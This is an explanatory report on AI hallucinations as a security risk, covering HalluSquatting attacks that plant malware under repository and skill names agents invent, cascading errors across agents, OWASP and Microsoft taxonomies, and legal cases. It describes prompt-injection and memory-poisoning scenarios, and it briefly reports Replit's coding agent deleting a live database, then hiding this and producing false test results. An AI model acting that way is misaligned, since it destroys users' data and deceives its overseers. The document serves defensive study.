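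An update to the tool helped more. With Gemini 3 Flash, the January 2026 version of Cursor's command-line tool invented the owner of librepods in 65% to 75% of runs. By April, the rate for the plain "clone" request had fallen to about 6%, though it was still 90% for "print a shell command". The headline rates for this attack may therefore soon be too high or too low.

Spira and colleagues recommend that developers build the search into the tool, so that an agent cannot fetch anything without searching first. In some tests, however, searching did not reliably lead the models to a project that shared its name with others. Search results can also be malicious. VPNCentral's *Bing AI pointed users to fake OpenClaw GitHub repos* reports that criminals uploaded malware to GitHub under believable names and that Microsoft's search assistant recommended it. The assistant did not invent these repositories,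 so a tool that searches also needs to check who owns the result.

### Invented skills

The second half of the study concerns OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. Users extend it with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a folder of instructions and sometimes code. Each skill has a display name for people and a unique identifier for software, and the two often differ.

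One popular skill, "Skill Vetter", has the identifier skill-vetter. When asked to "install skill vetter", OpenClaw dropped the first word and tried to install "vetter", an identifier that nobody had claimed, in 38 of 40 attempts across four models.

In a wider test of 14 skills with one model, 127 of 140 attempts led to an unclaimed identifier. The researchers chose these skills because their names seemed likely to cause trouble, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole marketplace. When they installed malicious skills on their own machine, the full attack succeeded in 40% to 100% of tests, depending on the assistant, the model and the attack. The lowest rate came from a model that read the skill's scripts first and sometimes refused to run them.

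Some of these errors are barely hallucinations. OpenClaw turned "DuckDuckGo Web Search" into duckduckgo-web-search, when the real identifier is ddg-web-search. A simple program that put hyphens between words would have made the same mistake. ClawHub could prevent it without improving the model, by reserving the obvious identifier for the skill with that display name.

The "botnets" in the paper's title are networks of computers that an attacker controls. The researchers ran hostile code only on their own machines and did not build such a network. The size of such a network would depend on how many people ask for new projects by name alone, which the tests do not measure. OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* (2026), another machine-written entry, describes the attack in the present tense, as though criminals were already using it, but the paper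 reports only a demonstration.

### How the vendors responded

Between February and May 2026, Spira and colleagues reported their findings to the companies and projects involved. Their paper includes the replies, many of them from bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws.

| Recipient | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Not a security risk on its site, where anyone may create a repository under an available name |
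| Google | Filed a bug for its product team to assess |
| Cline | Will consider warnings or other safeguards |
| Cursor | Not eligible for a reward, because the programme excludes prompt injection |
| OpenAI | Outside the programme without a further, verifiable effect on one of its services |
| Anthropic | Outside the programme, which excludes hallucinations and other companies' products |
| xAI | Outside the programme, but its safety team may evaluate the report |
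| OpenClaw | Out of scope, because a trusted user installed the skill |
| NanoClaw | Expected behaviour, because the agent runs in an isolated environment |
| ClawHub | Agreed that this is a supply chain risk, and is considering reserving risky names |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes prompt injection as a grey zone for bug bounty programmes, because the flaw lies in a model's behaviour more than in its code. That explains many of the refusals, and most are defensible individually. GitHub, for example, has to let people create repositories. But together the refusals leave the user poorly protected, because GitHub attributes the problem to the assistants, Anthropic notes that other companies make the assistants, and OpenClaw relies on the user's decision to install.

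OpenClaw's argument is the weakest of these, because the user decided to install a different skill. NanoClaw's is stronger, because isolation protects the rest of the computer, but an attacker could still take any passwords the agent can reach.

SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* reports that the researchers notified affected vendors before publication, but the paper lists Windsurf and Copilot among the vendors the team still intended to inform. However, GitHub, which makes Copilot, had received a report in February.

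### When an attacker causes the false reference

MITRE ATLAS has a separate technique, *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* (AML.T0067), for attackers who make a model's answer look more trustworthy than it is, rather than waiting for the model to make a mistake. It covers prompts that alter parts of the answer, such as its links, suggested next steps or citations.

MITRE's *Citations*, the entry for a narrower version of the technique, lists three variants: a wrong citation, a made-up one, and a correct citation of data that the attacker supplied. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a supplier's invoice for an AI accounting assistant to report a new bank account and cite the company's payment handbook as the source. An employee who checked only that the handbook exists would not discover that it does not mention the account.

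If the attacker had changed the handbook itself, reading it would appear to confirm the fraudulent claim. She would then need to find out who had edited it, or call the supplier on a number she already had.

The court cases that ChatGPT invented for lawyers do not belong under AML.T0067, because nobody manipulated the answers. An analyst who found a false citation would need the prompt and the documents that the model had read to tell whether someone had manipulated the answer or the model had invented the citation on its own. One incident can involve both AML.T0060 and AML.T0067. In some of the tests by Spira and colleagues, the squatted repository made the assistant tell its user to visit a web address as a necessary next step. Registering the repository fits AML.T0060, and planting the advice fits AML.T0067.

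### Who controls the names

Whether an outsider can exploit an invented reference depends much more on who hands out the names, and on what terms, than on the model. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* describes code editors that recommended extensions missing from Open VSX, the registry they used. A security company registered a harmless placeholder under one of the missing names, and users installed it more than 500 times. The names may not have come from a model, since an editor can take its recommendations from a fixed list.

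Cost is rarely an obstacle for attackers. A domain costs a few dollars, according to La Opinión, and most of the other names are free. The more useful differences are in the checks, which are listed in the last column of the table. As with packages, checking that a name exists isn't enough, so most of them compare the name with a source the attacker doesn't control.

| Reference | Who controls the names | Cost to an outsider | Check that would detect the invention |
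|---|---|---|---|
| Software package | A registry such as PyPI or npm | Free | Look it up in a list of packages that the company has approved |
| Web domain | Domain registries, through the companies that sell names | A few dollars | Compare it with the address on a bank card, contract or other trusted document |
| Subdomain or page on a real domain | The domain's owner | Not normally available | Open the address, which should fail |
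| Code repository | GitHub for account names, and each account's owner for the projects under it | Free | Follow the link from the project's own website and compare the owner |
| Agent skill | A marketplace such as ClawHub | Free | Copy the exact identifier from the skill's page and check the publisher |
| Editor extension | A registry such as Open VSX | Free | Check the publisher against the software maker's own instructions |
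| Court case or journal article | The court or publisher | Nothing to register | Find it in the court's or publisher's records and read it |

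## What changes when agents act on false output?

An agent that installs a package under a hallucinated name takes one wrong action. A false statement can do more damage if the agent stores it or passes it to another agent, because later steps may treat it as fact. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of 17 threats to agents, calls this a cascading hallucination.

### How an error survives

Agents can have short-term memory, which covers the current session, and long-term memory, which lasts between sessions. If a shop's support agent saves the note "Customers have 30 days to return items" without opening the returns policy, it can retrieve that note weeks later as a recorded fact, and the note probably won't show that the agent never checked the policy.

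Many agents also review their own work before they continue. OWASP warns that this can reinforce a false statement, since an agent that checks its answer against the same notes may find that they agree. Self-review is a weak check, but it modestly reduced invented package names in the test described earlier.

Tool output can make a false statement look confirmed. When a payment tool returns "success" for a refund, the message means only that the money moved, but another agent may read it as evidence that the shop's rules allowed the refund.

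Agents often send each other conclusions without the evidence behind them. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent mistakes a suspicious financial transaction for a legitimate one, and later agents validate the mistake and act on it. Even if the first agent had written "probably legitimate", a summary could easily drop the "probably".

### One false rule and three agents

Suppose the clothing shop replaces its chatbot with three agents that share a memory. The support agent answers customers, the refund agent decides claims and issues payments, and the help-page agent updates the shop's public help page from resolved cases. The written policy, which only employees can edit, still allows 14 days for returns.

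1. A customer asks how long she has to return a coat. The support agent answers "30 days" without opening the policy.
2. The agent reviews its answer, finds nothing in the conversation that contradicts it, and saves the 30-day rule in the shared memory.
3. On day 20 the customer asks for her money back. The refund agent reads the saved rule and pays her.
4. The help-page agent finds a resolved case that cites a 30-day rule, and publishes the rule.
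5. Another customer asks the same question. This time the support agent looks up the help page and accurately reports what it says.

The error is harder to find by the fifth step because the agent now has a source for it. The second answer isn't a hallucination under IBM's definition, because it agrees with the page the agent read.

A check could stop the false rule at several points.

| Point in the workflow | Check | What happens without it |
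|---|---|---|
| Before the support agent answers | Look up the written policy | The customer hears a false rule |
| Before it saves the rule | Require a link to the policy that supports the rule, and confirm that it does | All three agents can use the false rule |
| Before the refund agent pays | Have a separate program compare the purchase date with the policy | The shop loses money |
| Before the help page changes | Ask an employee to approve the new text | The error becomes a public source that the agents consult |
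| After someone finds the error | Trace where the rule went, remove every copy and review the affected refunds | The agents can learn the rule again from a remaining copy |

The check before saving probably gives the most benefit for the effort. The support agent may answer thousands of questions a day but save only a few new rules, so an employee could read every new rule. The shop would still need the check before payment, because the refund agent could make its own mistake about the rule.

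These checks work only if they use a source that the agents cannot change. If each of three independent checks caught 80% of false rules, 0.8% would pass all three. But if all three relied on the same help page, they would tend to miss the same errors, and up to 20% could get through.

### OWASP's threat T5

OWASP lists this problem as T5, Cascading Hallucination Attacks, in version 1.1 of its threat catalogue, from December 2025. It describes the threat in three places, and the descriptions differ:

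- The introductory discussion describes an agent that generates inaccurate information, which its memory, its tools or other agents then reinforce.
- The summary table describes attacks that exploit a model's tendency to generate plausible falsehoods, which can spread and disrupt decisions.
- The detailed entry describes attacks that exploit an agent's inability to tell fact from fiction.

The shop's false rule fits the first description well. It fits the other two only if "attack" includes accidents, since nobody attacked the shop.

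The detailed entry has four scenarios, and each of them begins with an attacker.

| Scenario | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Slips false product details into an agent's responses | The details build up in memory and logs, and later answers get worse |
| Software | Puts invented addresses for other software services into an agent's context | The agent tries to call those services and leaks data |
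| Healthcare | Plants a false treatment guideline in an agent's responses | The error builds on earlier hallucinations and leads to dangerous advice |
| Currency trading | Supplies false exchange rates | Agents trade at unrealistic prices and lose money |

The agents in the currency scenario could lose money without hallucinating. Even if they did every calculation correctly, they would be working from the false rates they received.

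OWASP's catalogue also includes an example without an attacker, in its sample threat model for smart-home cameras. The security agent hallucinates a security rule and tells other devices that failed attempts to get in are low risk. The sample threat models for an office assistant and an expenses agent don't list T5, so a company that copied either one would have to add it. An expenses agent could, for example, misread a receipt and pass the wrong total to the payment system.

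The catalogue's decision path could also lead a team to miss the threat. It has six questions about a system, and T5 comes under the one about whether the agent relies on stored memory for its decisions. A team whose agents exchange messages but keep no permanent records might answer no and skip T5, even though OWASP counts errors that spread through messages as part of it. The later question about multiple agents leads to T12, Agent Communication Poisoning, but that threat requires an attacker. The team could avoid this gap by counting short-term memory as stored memory.

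### Which of the recommended measures work without an attacker?

For T5, OWASP recommends validating output, limiting what agents may do, comparing several sources and correcting the system through feedback. It also asks for a second validation of AI-generated knowledge before anyone uses it in a critical decision. It acknowledges that this is hard at scale, since agents can produce claims faster than people can review them.

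More detailed advice appears in a playbook for both T5 and memory poisoning (T1), in which an attacker puts false data into an agent's memory. Its stated goal is to stop agents from storing, retrieving or spreading "manipulated data", and some of its measures do little against an agent's own mistakes.

Cryptographic validation, for example, can reveal that an outsider has altered a stored record. But the support agent has permission to write to the shop's memory, so its false rule would pass validation. An alarm for unusually frequent changes would also miss the rule, because the agent saved it only once.

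Comparing new information with previously established facts can make matters worse if the false 30-day rule is already in memory, because the comparison may flag the correct 14-day rule as the error. OWASP also recommends checking new knowledge against trusted sources before storing it, which is safer as long as the agents can't edit those sources.

Having several agents validate a memory entry helps less if they share a weakness. Even agents built on different models can make the same mistake, as when the five models in Churilov's study produced the same nonexistent package names.

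Source records and version history are probably the most useful measures against both threats. A source record would show that the 30-day rule came from the support agent, not the policy. Version history would let the shop restore the memory to its state before the error, though the shop would still have to find the affected refunds.

### Where T5 meets memory poisoning and misalignment

T1 and T5 overlap heavily in OWASP's examples. In one T1 scenario, an attacker puts incorrect refund policies into memory that several customer service agents share, and the agents then apply them. The first T5 scenario is almost the same, except that the attacker gets false product details into the agent's responses, and the details then enter its memory.

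A clearer rule would assign a falsehood to T1 when an outsider supplied it and to T5 when the agent produced it. This would put the shop's refund rule under T5 but move most or all of OWASP's four T5 scenarios to T1 or another attack category. The healthcare scenario would be the hardest to place because it combines a planted guideline with the agent's own hallucinations.

Whether an attacker or the agent wrote a false entry matters most after an incident. An employee who finds "Returns: 30 days" in the shared memory can't tell from the text who wrote it. If an attacker did, the shop must block the attacker's access and look for other changes. If the agent did, the shop must stop it from saving rules it hasn't checked. Restoring the memory is the right first step in either case, but the error could return if the shop does nothing else.

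The other difficult boundary is with T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, which covers agents that take harmful actions because they misinterpret their goals or pursue them by unacceptable means. OWASP's summary table distinguishes T7 from hallucination because the behaviour comes from advanced reasoning "rather than just random error or prompt failure".

Models often repeat the same invented name, so "random error" describes many hallucinations poorly. OWASP acknowledges some overlap between T7 and cascading hallucinations. Its description of T7, like that of T5, is inconsistent about the role of attackers. In the summary table, the behaviour arises without direct malicious input, but the detailed entry begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection or an agent's tendency to bypass constraints.

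In the smart-home threat model, two different threats can have similar results. In the T5 example, the agent spreads a false rule that failed access attempts are low risk. In the T7 example, the agent approves suspicious access requests to avoid annoying the user. Either could let a burglar in, and a log that recorded only the agent's decisions might not show why it made them.

If an agent approves a suspicious request and may have relied on a false security rule, an investigator could give it the correct rule and repeat the test. If the agent now refuses the request, the false rule was probably the cause. If it still approves, the investigator should examine what behavior its instructions and training encourage. Repeating the test is more reliable than asking the agent for its reasons, because a model can invent those too.

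### From the origin of a fault to its spread

On December 9, 2025, OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter, separate list that does not replace the threat catalogue of February 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced version 1.1 of the catalogue at the same time in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, as a minor update synchronised with the new list.

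The closest entry to T5 in the new list is ASI08, Cascading Failures. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, defines it as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents and causes more harm through their automated actions. This definition avoids the main problem with T5's name, because a "fault" can occur without an attacker and need not be a hallucination. *Cascading Failures*, a lesson from the software security company Snyk, likewise distinguishes ASI08 by how a fault spreads, whatever its origin.

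Sotiropoulos gives the example of a company that uses agents to defend its network. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, either because it hallucinated or because someone planted a false alert. The other agents act on the alert and disconnect computers, which shuts down the company's services.

His explanation of how ASI08 works is less clear than this example. It mentions only attackers who plant false content, in nearly the same words as his explanation of ASI06, which covers memory poisoning. This may be an editing mistake, since the example allows for hallucination.

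A team that concentrates on spread can limit the damage before it knows the cause. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* recommends circuit breakers between the agent that plans and the one that acts. A circuit breaker is a program that stops a series of actions when it reaches a limit, and PointGuard AI sells such controls. The company in the example could let its agents disconnect five computers and require a person's approval for the sixth. In a real attack on six computers, disconnecting the sixth would also have to wait for that approval.

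Slow spread is harder to detect. According to SC Media, OWASP's symptoms of cascading failures include rapid propagation and spread from one customer's environment to another's. The shop's 30-day rule might cause only two wrong refunds a day, which would hardly look like a cascade. The shop would be more likely to notice the errors by comparing a sample of refunds with the written policy.

The change of emphasis also leaves out one small case that T5 includes, a single agent that stores its own error and keeps relying on it. Sotiropoulos defines ASI08 in terms of linked agents, and ASI06 requires an adversary. OWASP's separate list for language model applications covers this case under LLM07:2026 Misinformation, so a team should use the two lists together.

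### Where trust and supply chain cases go

The table gives the closest entries for several related cases. The matches are approximate, except for the Replit case, which OWASP places itself.

| Case | Threat catalogue, version 1.1 | Top 10 for Agentic Applications |
|---|---|---|
| An agent invents a rule, and other agents act on it | T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks | ASI08 Cascading Failures |
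| An attacker plants a false rule in memory | T1 Memory Poisoning | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning |
| An attacker changes messages between agents | T12 Agent Communication Poisoning | ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| A person approves a harmful action because an agent's explanation seems reliable | T15 Human Manipulation, if an attacker is involved | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
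| An agent uses a malicious tool from outside | T17 Supply Chain Compromise | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| Replit's coding agent deletes a database | T17 Supply Chain Compromise | ASI10 Rogue Agents |

ASI09 is the closest entry to overreliance, but Sotiropoulos defines it by attackers who exploit a user's excessive trust. In his example, an attacker uses a false memory entry to influence how an office assistant verifies policy requirements. The assistant then says that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the requirements, and an employee approves the fraudulent payment.

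The employee would need the same protection if the assistant had invented the verification by itself. The definition of ASI09 excludes that case, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe ASI09 more broadly in their announcement, as confident explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. A team that uses the list should therefore adopt the broader reading.

A hallucinated package belongs under ASI04 once an attacker has registered it. Sotiropoulos stresses the tools, prompts and other agents that a system loads while it runs. These are harder to check in advance than a fixed list of packages. If an agent loads a malicious tool and passes its false results to other agents, ASI08 also applies.

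The Replit incident is harder to classify. According to OWASP, the company's coding agent hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP blames poor separation between test and production systems, inadequately isolated tools and unvalidated prompts. None of these is a compromised outside component, so it is unclear why the incident appears under supply chain attacks.

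Sotiropoulos files the same incident under ASI10 and describes the hallucination differently, as an invented maintenance task. He also reports the chief executive's statement that the agent hid the deletion and lied about it. ASI10 fits better if the deception is the main concern. But the false output and the agent's power to delete a live database explain the damage more directly than the deception does, since the agent could have deleted the database without hiding it afterwards.

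### Do experiments support the category?

The most relevant experiment, MAS-FIRE, deliberately introduced faults into multi-agent systems to test how the systems handled them. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, compares this method with an established practice in distributed computing, where engineers break part of a system to see whether the rest keeps working.

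The study used 15 types of fault. Eight occur within one agent, including hallucination, memory loss and choosing the wrong tool. The other seven occur between agents, including ambiguous instructions, endless message loops and "blind trust".

Meiklejohn reports that linear pipelines, in which each agent passes its work to the next, were extremely vulnerable, while systems that repeated and revised their work were much more resilient, scoring 79% to 91%. Results also varied by model. Under blind trust, GPT-5 scored 6.3% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5's strict compliance with instructions. Both models now have successors, so the gap may have changed, but the result is a reason not to assume that more capable models are more likely to reject false output from other agents.

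Shared message pools, which let all the agents read the same messages, neutralised memory faults and gave an advantage of 25%. This is compatible with OWASP's warning about shared memory because losing information differs from storing false information. An agent that forgets the returns policy can recover it from a shared record, but if that record is false, all the agents can read the error.

These results support ASI08 better than T5. They suggest that the connections between agents strongly affect how much damage a fault does, which is a good reason to have a category for spread. They give less reason to single out hallucination, which was one of 15 faults. Because the researchers introduced the faults themselves, the experiment can't show how often cascades begin in ordinary use. The scores for coping with faults also don't measure how many agents repeated a particular false statement.

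There is also little evidence from real incidents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks on OWASP's list are not theoretical, and they name incidents or demonstrated attacks for six of the ten entries, but ASI08 is not one of the six. The invented package name react-codeshift is only a partial example, because people did some of the copying that spread it.

### How Microsoft divides the same failures

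Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the taxonomy divides failures into security and safety failures, and also into novel ones (unique to agents) and existing ones (shared with other AI systems). Security failures cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity in the agent system. Safety failures usually harm users or society.

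In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues list hallucinations as an existing safety failure and define them as responses that present incorrect information as fact. They consider hallucinations more serious in agents because agents have more autonomy and people trust them more. In their example, an agent that controls laboratory robots invents a melting point that is too high, then damages the equipment by heating a material to that temperature.

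This example involves neither an attacker nor a second agent, so it shows the danger of acting on false output more clearly than any of OWASP's T5 scenarios. But the entry doesn't discuss how a hallucination might spread. Bryan and colleagues describe spreading under another safety failure, bias amplification, in which an agent stores a user's biased views or passes its own bias to other agents. A false refund rule could spread in the same ways.

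Microsoft also lists memory poisoning under security and hallucinations under safety, while OWASP puts the two close together. Microsoft's split makes it clearer whether an attacker is involved, but the shop's false rule could go to either of two teams, depending on whether an attacker planted it or the model made it up.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories in version 2.0, none of which covers errors an agent makes on its own. The closest is session context contamination, in which an adversary introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's later steps. An agent's own early mistake could have the same effect. The update draws on a year of red team tests, which simulate attacks and so mostly find failures that an attacker can cause.

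Some of the new advice is still useful for accidental errors. Microsoft recommends that approval requests summarise the tool call itself, not the agent's description of it. In the shop, an employee would then see "Pay $180 for a coat bought 20 days ago" instead of "Pay a refund that meets our 30-day policy", and would be more likely to notice the mistake.

Microsoft's division between safety and security is less clear when an agent damages its own system. The Replit agent deleted a live database, which is a security failure by Microsoft's definition because it is a loss of availability. But the deletion began with a hallucination, which Microsoft lists under safety.

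## Does a hallucination count as a security failure when nobody attacks?

Microsoft lists hallucinations as a safety failure, OWASP puts misinformation on a security list, and several AI companies' bug bounty programmes don't pay for false output alone. In the package and domain cases, the attacker makes the hallucination a security problem. Without an attacker, whether it counts as a security failure depends on what security is supposed to protect, and the answer affects which team deals with the error.

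### Three kinds of harm without an attacker

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

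In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot told people. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees.

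OWASP uses this case as an example of misinformation from language models and mentions "operational disruptions", but the decision describes only a dispute over one passenger's fare. The chatbot also may not have been a language model. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it shortly before ChatGPT's release, when many customer service chatbots still followed scripts. The case shows that a company can be liable for a chatbot's false statement, but the statement isn't a confirmed hallucination.

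*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) has a much clearer link to a language model. A passenger's lawyers filed a brief in New York that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the invented cases after the court questioned them.

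Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about invented material in filings. The Associated Press put his count at about 490 in late October 2025. He was then adding at least two cases a day, a pace that would have taken the total past 1,000 during 2026. The database includes only cases where someone noticed the problem and a court dealt with it, so the true number of filings with invented citations is higher. Many of the entries involve people who represent themselves, so stricter rules for lawyers would not prevent all such filings.

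False vulnerability reports do a different kind of harm, because they take time from people who may never have used a model. The curl project, which maintains free software for transferring data over the internet, paid rewards for several years to people who reported security flaws. Some reporters began submitting convincing descriptions, written by a language model, of flaws that did not exist in the code. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, gave early examples in his blog post *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (January 2024). In one, the reporter answered the team's questions with further plausible text, and the team took some time to realise there was no flaw.

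In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were low-quality AI output and that only about 5% identified a real vulnerability. Three or four members of the security team usually spend between half an hour and three hours each on a report, so a single false one can take up between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send such reports.

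Bad reports are not new. In the 2024 post, Stenberg counted 415 reports since the reward programme began, of which 64 (about 15%) were real vulnerabilities. The fall to 5% is large, but he judged by eye which reports came from a model, and a careless person can also report a flaw that doesn't exist. The problem is the lack of checking rather than the use of AI. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible bugs that AI tools had found, and the project made about 50 fixes as a result.

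People lost money and time in these cases, though nobody broke into a system or leaked secrets. The lost time often belonged to someone who didn't choose to use the model, such as an opposing lawyer who has to search for a court case that doesn't exist.

### OWASP's incident record

According to ReversingLabs, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents for its 2026 list from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers to sort the incidents into categories and found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about 14%, did not affect the ranking.

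In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), OWASP's project leads explain why the community vote kept three-quarters of the weight. They call the list "a consensus product" and did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of people who work on these systems. They expected the quarter given to incident data to be enough to move a risk by a tier where opinion and evidence differed sharply.

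Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the incident record, which Invicti calls the widest gap on the list. Prompt injection, by contrast, came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. The vote and the incidents agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure and on excessive agency, which rose to third place.

In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, Mend.io, a company that sells software security tools, explains the gap by saying that practitioners spend their days on attacks, such as injection, leaks and poisoning, and so give less thought to failures that nobody causes on purpose. This is plausible, but some voters may know how often false answers occur and still rank misinformation low because they consider it the quality team's job.

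ReversingLabs quotes Advait Patel, a security engineer who works on another OWASP project, making a similar point. He says the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while incidents show what has caused harm. If so, the gap between the two doesn't prove that either side made a mistake.

### How a quarter of the weight moves a rank

A small invented example shows how the weighting can change a position. Suppose a list has ten risks, and each risk's combined score is

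score = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank in the incidents,

with the lowest score placed first. One place in the vote then matters as much as three places in the incident record. The three risks that voters placed seventh, eighth and ninth have these scores:

| Risk | Rank in the vote | Rank in the incidents | Combined score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 9 | 2 | 7.25 | 7 |
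| Leaked instructions | 7 | 9 | 7.50 | 8 |
| Flawed document search | 8 | 7 | 7.75 | 9 |

False answers rise two places. They can't rise further, because a risk that voters ranked sixth would score at most 7.00 even if it ranked last in the incidents. So in this example, a very strong incident record only modestly improves the rank of a risk that got a low vote.

OWASP must have used a different calculation. Under this formula, prompt injection would score at least 3.5, because it came first in the vote and no higher than eleventh in the incidents. Sensitive information disclosure would score 2.0 and take first place if it came second in both, but prompt injection stayed first in the published list.

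OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, which would preserve the size of a lead. Suppose prompt injection received 100 points in the vote and 5 for incidents, while information disclosure received 70 and 80. The weighted totals would be 76.25 and 72.5, and prompt injection would keep first place because of its 30-point lead in the vote.

Whatever the exact method, seventh place is a compromise between two very different results, so it doesn't show that misinformation is less dangerous than the six risks ranked above it. A team could instead start by looking at what its own system does. A shop whose chatbot can pay refunds has more reason to worry about false answers than a company that uses a model only to suggest titles for internal memos.

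### What the counts leave out

The incident record depends on who reports what, and its two kinds of source probably favour different risks. Vulnerability databases mostly collect product flaws, usually found by researchers looking for ways to break in. A database of AI harms is more likely to include a chatbot that misled a customer. If OWASP had taken twice as many records from the second kind of source, misinformation would probably have ranked even higher without being any more common.

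Publicity also affects which hallucinations get recorded. An invented citation in a court filing leaves a public document and often a written ruling. An employee who makes a bad decision because of a chatbot's false answer may never find out that the answer was false, and a company that does find out has little reason to publish the error. The record probably misses most false output, and it may make some kinds look more important than they are because courts and journalists document them well.

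OWASP's project leads attribute the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". They argue that teams work hard to block these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach the databases and the count understates the risk. Invicti goes further and says that low counts mean the defences are working.

The argument is reasonable, but the counts can't confirm it. A low count could mean good defences, few attacks, or many attacks that nobody noticed. To tell these apart, researchers would need to count attempts as well as successes, or compare well-protected applications with poorly protected ones. Without that evidence, an advocate could explain away a low count for almost any risk. The leads partly avoid this problem because they use the argument for a risk that voters had already ranked first.

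Incident counts also don't measure severity. Air Canada's C$812 case and a theft of a million customer records would each count as one incident. The ranking measures how often misinformation appears, not what it costs, so it doesn't support Mend.io's claim that the most expensive failures in the record are those with no attacker. It also doesn't show how many of the misinformation incidents lacked an attacker, because OWASP's category covers planted falsehoods as well as spontaneous ones.

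The counts also don't account for how widely each kind of system is used. If a thousand companies run customer service chatbots for every one that lets a model control a payment system, chatbots could produce more incidents even if each was much safer. A team that wants to know the risk of its own system has to measure a rate, such as false answers per thousand conversations.

Classification can introduce further errors. Suppose that 1,000 of the 6,639 incidents actually involved misinformation, and that the classifiers identified 90% of them but also wrongly included 5% of the other 5,639. The total would be 900 + 282 = 1,182 cases, an overestimate of 18%. An error of that size might not matter for a risk that leads by a wide margin, but it could change the order of two risks with similar counts.

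The categories themselves make classification harder because they mix causes with effects. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), from a French-language security site, describes a diagram in which OWASP arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring holds the entry points, which are prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring holds excessive agency and three other risks that pass on or amplify the damage. The centre holds the final effects, which are misinformation, data disclosure and excessive consumption.

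Under this arrangement, one incident can fall into several categories. If hidden text in a web page makes a model give a false answer, prompt injection is the entry point and misinformation is the effect. A classifier given only the false answer may record the misinformation and miss the prompt injection. Such labels could explain some of the gap between the two risks, in addition to any effect of good defences.

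The diagram also fits attacks better than accidents. The Air Canada case had no hostile entry point, so an analyst who started from the outer ring might find nothing to record. OWASP's definition of misinformation doesn't require an entry point, so it is the safer guide to what to include.

Despite these limits, harmful false output appears often enough in public records to deserve more attention than practitioners gave it in the vote. The records don't establish whether that attention should come from security teams.

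### Where the rulebooks draw the line

Bug bounty rules define security failures most narrowly. OpenAI's programme, which opened in 2023, excluded the content of model responses unless a problem had a further security effect that OpenAI could verify on one of its services. Google's 2023 reward criteria for AI products also excluded hallucinations and factual errors in a user's own session, and directed people to a separate channel for reporting content. OpenAI and Anthropic took a similar position in their 2026 replies to the HalluSquatting researchers.

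These rules mostly set out what a company will pay for. If OpenAI paid for every false answer, anyone could earn money by asking obscure questions, and its staff would face the same flood of reports that exhausted curl's maintainers. Many bounty programmes also exclude attacks that overload a service or trick its employees, though these are clearly security problems. Excluding something from a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence that a company considers it harmless or outside security.

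NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, is narrower by design. The 2025 edition classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, such as making a system unavailable, violating its integrity, compromising privacy or enabling misuse. It treats an integrity violation as an attack that makes a system perform badly in a way that suits the attacker. The returns chatbot's 30-day answer doesn't fit this scheme unless an attacker caused it. NIST covers accidental errors separately, as confabulation, in its generative AI profile.

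The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of software and hardware weaknesses, places the fault in the application. CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", covers products that use a generative AI component whose behaviour nobody can directly control, but don't sufficiently check its output against their security, content or privacy policy. The entry applies whether or not an attacker influenced the output. The weakness is the insufficient check, so a hallucination alone doesn't qualify.

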